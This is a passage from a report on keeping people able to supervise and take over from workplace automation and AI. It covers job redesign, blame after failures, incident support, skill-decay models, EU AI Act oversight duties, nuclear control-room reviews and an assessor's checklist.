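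Even these figures may be too favourable, because the effects were substantially larger in studies without a separate comparison group. Those studies only compared the same people before and after, and staff might have improved anyway. *Psychological resilience-building programmes at work* reviewed 19 programmes and found that 11 produced at least one significant immediate gain in resilience. It judged it too early to draw firm conclusions because the programmes defined and measured resilience inconsistently.

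The courses still have some value. For people at greater risk of stress, the benefits in the meta-analysis grew over time instead of fading. One-to-one formats such as coaching worked best, followed by group classes, while computer-based courses were among the least effective. An employer with a limited budget would do better to offer coaching to the people who most need it than to offer everyone an online module. A general resilience course also cannot replace stress exposure training.

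William Fleming of the University of Oxford studied well-being schemes using survey data from 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations. He found no benefit from schemes aimed at individuals and argued that employers have to change the workplace as well as the worker, as AIHS reported in *Research suggests "more ambition" is needed to improve workplace wellbeing* (2024). He expected changes to schedules, management, staffing and job design to help more.

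Fleming's study is open to the same objection as the surveys of AI use. People who sign up for a stress course may be struggling more than their colleagues, which could hide a real benefit. Even if the courses do nothing, employers need separate evidence that changing the jobs themselves works.

In a study by Bond and Bunce (2001), staff helped to reorganise their own work to give themselves more choice over how they did it. A year later, their mental health, sickness absence and self-rated performance had improved, and the researchers traced the improvement to greater control. An older study by Wall and colleagues (1990) is closer to the subject of automation. It followed factory machine operators whose managers let them deal with faults that specialists had previously handled. Machines that often developed faults stood idle for less time, and the operators reported more satisfaction with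 the work itself and less pressure.

Researchers in these studies can rarely assign whole workplaces at random, so other changes at the same time may explain some of the improvement. Reorganising work is also slow, and much harder to arrange and test than a course. It can fail if managers ask for suggestions and then ignore them. Some people will not want more responsibility, particularly if it comes without more time or pay.

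Employers have reasons to change the job first beyond the comparison of average effects. If the claims handler has 50 letters to check and no time to read them, a course may help them feel calmer, but they still cannot check the letters properly. Lowering the target helps with both the strain and the checking. If the surveillance study is right, resilience also protects people least where monitoring is heaviest. Employers should fix the causes of strain that they control and offer individual help for what remains.

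### Who takes the blame when automation fails

After an accident, the person closest to the machine may be held responsible for a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. She argues that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

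In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and lacked ways of dealing with their complacency.

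The driver in this case was partly responsible, because she could have put the phone away. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene. People predictably do that job badly, so punishing only her would leave the next driver in the same position.

Fear of blame is a poor way to make people careful, and it gives them a reason to hide mistakes. Some managers worry that people will become careless without it, but in the experiment on selecting job applicants, reminders of responsibility did not lead to more thorough checking. An organisation can still discipline someone who knowingly ignores a rule they could have followed.

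Before holding an operator responsible, an investigator should find out whether:

- the display showed that something was wrong
- the operator had enough time to understand it and act
- they had a control that worked, and permission to use it
- they had recently practised what they needed to do
- the employer had given them time to check the machine properly

If the answer to any of these is no, some of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed, bought or managed the system. A driver who needed four seconds to take over but had only two could not have prevented the crash by trying harder. It is better to ask these questions before the system goes into use, when the employer can still fix any problems they reveal. Operators will then know what they are responsible for and have less reason to fear stepping in.

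### Newark and support after an incident

On 28 April 2025, air traffic controllers in Philadelphia who were guiding aircraft into and out of Newark airport, near New York, lost radar and radio contact with them for up to 90 seconds. A telecommunications line had failed, and its backup did not take over immediately. AI was not involved. No aircraft collided, but several controllers took trauma leave under a federal law that allows up to 45 days' paid absence after an injury or a traumatic event at work.

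These controllers were doing the job themselves when the equipment failed, and they had not become complacent or lost their skills. For a short time they were fully responsible for the aircraft but could do almost nothing to help them. This would probably have frightened even the most resilient person. Employers should not treat distress after such an incident as a sign that someone is unsuited to the work.

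With controllers on leave, delays and cancellations at Newark continued for days, because the facility was already short of staff and the FAA could not quickly replace specialists in that airspace. If five people in a team of 20 take leave, the other 15 must either do a third more work each or handle less traffic. The extra work could exhaust them, and they may have been through the same incident, so it is safer for an employer to decide in advance which work will stop.

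On the day of an incident, a supervisor should relieve the people involved as soon as someone can safely take over, make sure they can get home and tell them who will contact them next. Colleagues trained in peer support can help because they understand the job. Nobody should have to describe their feelings to a group. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, advises against using psychological debriefing to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. It recommends follow-up within a month for people with milder symptoms. Effective treatments exist for those who develop the disorder.

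The organisation still needs a factual review of what happened, including what people saw and did, but it should keep that review separate from counselling. Otherwise, staff may fear that what they tell a counsellor will count against them.

People also need to know that the employer has dealt with the cause. On 9 May, 11 days after the first failure, the Philadelphia controllers' radar went dark again for about 90 seconds. Counselling cannot restore confidence in equipment that keeps failing. Before staff return, a manager should explain what failed, what the organisation has repaired and what to do if it happens again. A simulator session and a few shifts beside a colleague would let staff check whether they are ready to work alone.

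### What a manager should do and track

A manager can start by spending a day with the people who use the system and listing what they do, what they decide and what they only approve. These users should then help choose what to change, because they know which tasks are tedious and which make the job worth doing. The possible changes in the table are inferences from the evidence above, so a manager should try them on one or two teams first.

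| Part of the job | What to do | What to track |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Agree before the AI arrives how people will use the time it saves | Output targets, overtime and missed breaks |
| Control | Let people choose when to use the AI, where this is safe | How often they can change the order or method of their work |
| Variety and skill | Give people whole pieces of work to do, with demanding solo tasks early in the day | Hours a week spent only approving |
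| Feedback | Tell people how their own decisions turned out | The share of their decisions whose outcome they learn |
| Contact with others | Keep time for discussing difficult cases with colleagues | Whether those discussions still take place |
| Monitoring | Collect only what safety or quality requires, and explain its use | Each item collected and the decisions it has informed |
| Responsibility | Write down what each person can stop or overrule | What happened to people who did so |
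| Support after an incident | Name the people who will provide relief, contact and cover | Time to first contact, and whether follow-up took place |

The manager should also ask staff a few questions about interest, boredom, control and strain before the system arrives and every few months afterwards. Averages from small teams are imprecise. If individual changes on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average change has a margin of error of about 0.5 points for a team of 12 and about 0.16 points for 100 people. Combining teams makes the result more precise and protects anonymity, though it can hide one team that is doing badly. Records of sickness absence and resignations are worth tracking too, because they cover people who have stopped answering surveys.

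Questions about mental health should come from an occupational health service rather than a manager, because people who suspect that their answers will affect their appraisal will say they are fine. The service can help those who ask without naming them to their manager, who needs only group results.

The survey of professional writers by Varanasi and colleagues suggests that satisfaction scores alone can mislead. Seeing AI mainly as a rival was associated with more skill maintenance, but also with lower satisfaction and greater strain. Writers who saw it strongly as both a rival and a collaborator reported high productivity and high skill maintenance, but were less satisfied than those who saw it only as a collaborator. Managers should therefore compare satisfaction with the results of unaided tests. If a contented team's unaided scores are falling, it needs more practice. A skilled team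 under growing strain needs a different workload or more control over its work.

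## Assigning budgets and duties, and checking the result

Practice, unaided tests and drills take paid time, and a manager can cancel them without any immediate effect. The savings from automation appear in this year's accounts, but the loss of skill may go unnoticed until the automation fails, perhaps years later and under a different manager. Trained staff may also leave, so the employer that paid for their training may not benefit from it.

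Good results can hide a loss of skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiation-oncology staff who used AI to plan treatments. The clinic treated more patients, with slightly better plans, but some staff worried that they were losing their expertise. One feared that if the system went down for a week, they would not remember quickly enough how to work without it. These personal accounts do not measure how much skill anyone lost.

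In *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM), Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University predicts that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". He and his colleague Janet Rafner want organisations to track human capacity as well as technical performance. Their measures include employees' confidence in using AI, but this would not show whether anyone could do the job without it.

### A model of the employer's choice

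In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to calculate how much a profit-seeking firm would invest in its human fallback. They did not fit the model to data, so it shows only what follows from their assumptions.

A worker and an AI system share a task over two periods. The worker alone gets a share *s* of cases right, and the AI gets a larger share, *a*. The AI fails with probability *p*, and the worker then does the task alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, *h*, which runs from 0, when it leaves everything to the AI, to 1, when the worker is fully involved. While the AI is working, the share of cases they get right is

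*a* − *d* × *h* × (*a* − *s*),

where *d* is how much the worker's involvement affects the result. Because the worker is less accurate than the AI, engagement lowers today's output. It also changes the worker's skill by the next period:

change in *s* = (1 − *p*) × [*h* × (*k* × *p* + *e*) − *e*] × (*a* − *s*).

Here *e* is the rate at which skill erodes while the AI does the work, and *k* is the rate of learning. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they need both good output to learn from and chances to work alone.

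Skill stays constant when *h* = *e* / (*k* × *p* + *e*). With *e* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, the firm has to keep people more involved as failures become rarer.

| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed to keep skill constant |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 57% |
| 10% of the time | 86% |
| 1% of the time | 98% |

A hypothetical example shows why a firm might let a worker's skill decline. Suppose the AI gets 90% of cases right and fails 10% of the time, the worker alone gets 60% right, and *d* is 0.05. In the second period, the firm leaves everything to the AI, because the model has no later period in which the worker's skill could be useful.

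| | No engagement in the first period | Full engagement in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cases per 1,000, first period | 870 | 856.5 |
| Worker's unaided accuracy, second period | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Correct cases per 1,000, second period | 861.9 | 871.4 |

Full engagement loses 13.5 correct cases now and gains about 9.5 later, so it is a net loss for the firm even before counting the higher wage of a more skilled worker. If an error during a failure cost the firm twice as much as an ordinary error, the later gain would be worth about 19 ordinary cases and engagement could be worthwhile. The firm's choice therefore depends on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for. If patients or customers bear most of that harm, the firm will invest too little from society's point of view. The model also has only two periods, so it leaves out any benefit from skills that last longer.

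### Which workers the firm keeps engaged

When workers cannot change employers, the firm in the model sets a target level of skill and engages people just enough to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most engagement, and those who would stay above the target without it get none. This pattern depends on the model's assumption that each further gain in skill raises wages by more than the last, which makes skill cheapest to build in the least skilled workers. Singh and colleagues explain the pattern partly by saying that the least skilled have the most to learn, but in their equations a wider gap between worker and AI raises the output lost through engagement in the same proportion as the learning.

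Job mobility can reverse this pattern. If two firms pay the same market wage, each can still attract workers by offering a job that builds their skills. This works best with people who are almost as good as the AI, because keeping them engaged reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. The firms may then invest in their best workers and neglect the weakest. That is risky in a control room or hospital, where whoever is on duty has to take over when the system fails.

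Worker mobility can also reduce firms' investment in skills. If workers give little weight to the skills a job builds, firms invest no more than they would without mobility, and usually less, because a rival may get the benefit. In one of the paper's examples, one of two identical firms engages its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns 3.6% more per worker by hiring people the first has trained. The example assumes an AI that initially fails 72% of the time, so it shows only that free-riding can be profitable.

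The effect of better AI on engagement depends on whether the AI does better work when it functions or fails less often. Without mobility, a future AI that does better work does not change how much the firm engages people now, because the firm needs their skill only when the AI fails. A future AI that fails less often reduces engagement. With mobility, better work by the AI increases engagement because people have more to learn, while fewer failures can increase or reduce it. In the paper's example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, but few employers would buy such a system. Where failures are already rare, making them rarer tends to reduce engagement with or without mobility.

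The model also assumes that people who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill however little they use it. Employers therefore cannot use it to predict whether experts who start out better than the AI will lose skill, though these may be the people they most need to keep.

### AI that is reliable but not perfect

In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor describe a model from their work with James Siderius of how workers choose whether to check an AI's output. Workers check an AI that they know is bad, and they can safely skip checking one that is perfect. The danger is an AI that makes errors but is right often enough that people pass on its work unchecked. Because workers bear only part of the cost of those errors, the firm has to offer stronger incentives to keep them checking. Improving the AI can then reduce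 profits, because it makes checking even less attractive.

Singh and colleagues assume that a firm can set engagement directly, but the Dartmouth model suggests that a firm can pay for engagement and not get it. For example, a radiologist who is supposed to review every scan may just click through them. The moderately unreliable AI that offers the most learning in Singh and colleagues' model may also be the one people are most tempted to stop checking. Shumsky and Taylor therefore advise leaders to test whether people can still spot errors, as well as checking output quality.

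The Dartmouth researchers also found that making skills easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people expect to catch up later. This is a reason not to rely on refresher courses alone. For complex work, their model often leads to one of two extremes: a workforce of mostly non-experts who rely on the AI, or one of experts who stay fully engaged. An employer that wants engaged experts should choose that outcome deliberately, since cutting practice a little each year could lead to a workforce that relies on the AI.

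### Who should hold the budget

An employer should set the fallback budget when it approves the automation, while it is still estimating the savings. Suppose an AI system saves each worker four hours a week. If the employer sets aside a tenth of that time, each worker gets 24 minutes a week, or almost 21 hours a year, for unaided work, tests and drills. The right share depends on how quickly people forget the task and how serious a failure would be.

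The manager whose targets benefit from the savings should not have sole power to cancel practice. A head of safety or quality could hold the practice budget, see how well people perform without the automation, and restrict its use when too few of them can take over its work. Line managers would schedule the practice, and whoever runs the system would tell them about failures and updates. If the organisation cancels practice for several months, a senior executive should sign a statement accepting the risk.

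Employers may still worry about paying for skills that staff take to a competitor. Jobs that build skill can help keep staff, but a firm cannot count on that. A trade body or regulator could require every employer in an industry to meet the same training standard, so that none gains by leaving the training to others.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, which use them at work. Three of its articles are most relevant here, and a July 2026 amendment changed what one of them requires and when the other two apply.

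Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The regulation states that organisations do not have to guarantee a particular level for any individual. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although some countries may not have set up those authorities by then.

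The legal definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A radiologist could meet this definition and still be unable to read a scan without AI. Even under the stricter original wording, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, advised that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew.

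Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any literacy programme meets the requirements of Article 4. They propose a documented competence assessment for everyone who oversees a high-risk system, with a review at least once a year or when the system changes. That would be much better than an attendance record. But the abilities they list concern the AI, such as recognising malfunctions and knowing when to override it, so an employer would still need to test separately whether people can do the task itself.

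Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias. These requirements do not ensure that the person who stops a system can then do its work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the law can guarantee that people are able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. It recommends requiring people to demonstrate that they can override the system.

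Article 26 comes closest to requiring proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers before using it at their workplace. A regulator could reasonably argue that competence includes being able to do the task, but the article does not define the term or require a test. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked about oversight often point to an organisational chart.

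Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious enough risk. An employer whose staff can no longer do the work without the system would then have to stop the service too. The article doesn't require a plan for such a suspension, so an assessor should ask for one.

Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for listed purposes. These include employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the articles will apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities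 must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an older recruitment system for years without either article applying.

The two articles also leave out much of the work where people supervise automation. Aircraft, cars, trains and, since July 2026, machinery come under their own safety laws, and the EU has to add equivalent requirements to those laws separately. An ordinary writing or programming assistant is high-risk only if an employer uses it for a listed purpose, so often only the literacy duty applies.

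### How US regulators review nuclear control rooms

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors work behind new control rooms and major changes to existing ones. Its 2012 edition has 12 elements, including dividing tasks between people and machines, deciding staffing levels, designing displays and developing training. The guide is not a regulation, and an applicant can propose another way to satisfy the regulator.

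The verification and validation element includes trials called integrated system validation, which provide a kind of evidence that the AI Act does not require. Crews who represent the plant's future operators work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, including some in which instruments or displays fail. The applicant must set the pass criteria in advance. Under another element, the plant should monitor whether people's performance holds up after the control room enters service.

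Validation tests the design with a sample of crews, so it does not show whether a particular operator can still do the job five years later. When the 2012 edition came out, separate licensing rules required each operator to pass an operating test every year and a written examination about every two years. These tests show unaided skill only if the examiners switch off the relevant automation.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require proof that the overseer can still do the task? |
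|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee, override and stop | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | It requires competence but no test |
| NUREG-0711 | Simulator trials of the whole control room | Yes, for sample crews and the failures tested |

### An assessor's checklist

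An employer can therefore comply with the AI Act and still have nobody who could take over. The checklist below requires evidence of what people can do, whether or not the law does. The assessor should choose which people, shifts and dates to examine, because an employer will offer its best examples. If someone has no result, the employer cannot count that person as a proven fallback, though they may have the skill.

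Overall pass rates can hide gaps in the rota. Suppose 14 of 20 operators have passed an unaided test in the past year, and two of the 20 are on duty at a time. If the employer assigns shifts at random, the chance that neither has passed is 6/20 × 5/19, or about 8%. With three shifts a day, that is about 86 shifts a year when nobody on duty has passed the test in the past year. The assessor should compare the test results with the actual rota.

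| Duty | What to ask for | A merely formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the automation | Test results for a fault in the process and for a failure of the automation itself | The supplier's accuracy figure for normal work |
| Decide which skills to keep | A list of automated tasks, with the fallback for each, the time they have to act and the skills the organisation has given up | "A human is always in the loop" |
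| Fund the fallback | Hours planned and used per person, and who approved each cancellation | A training budget spent entirely on how to use the AI |
| Assign oversight | The rota, each person's latest unaided result, and cases in which someone stopped or overruled the system | An organisational chart |
| Teach people about the AI | Results from an exercise containing the system's typical errors | Certificates from a general course |
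| Keep reviewers attentive | The number of planted errors and the share caught, with the time allowed for each review | A complete log of approvals |
| Design the takeover | Response times for the slowest people as well as the average, and what the system does if nobody responds | A demonstration by the supplier's own staff |
| Make faults visible | A recording of a test in which a sensor or data feed fails silently | A list of alarms |
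| Help learners work alone | Their scores without the assistant, at the start and several months later | Their output with the assistant, or their satisfaction with it |
| Check experienced staff | Dated results from supervised tests without AI, with the number tested and a comparison group | Staff ratings of their own skill |
| Schedule practice | The longest gap for each person, the conditions and the score on the first attempt | An attendance sheet |
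| Train for failure | Separate times for detection, diagnosis and recovery in a drill with an undisclosed fault, and a retest of whatever went wrong | A pass in a drill whose script everyone knew |
| Protect motivation and mental health | Changes made to jobs after staff raised problems, group survey results over time, and the time to first contact after the last incident | Completion figures for a resilience course |
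| Work without the system | A record of a shift run by hand, with the amount of work completed and left undone | A continuity plan that nobody has tried |
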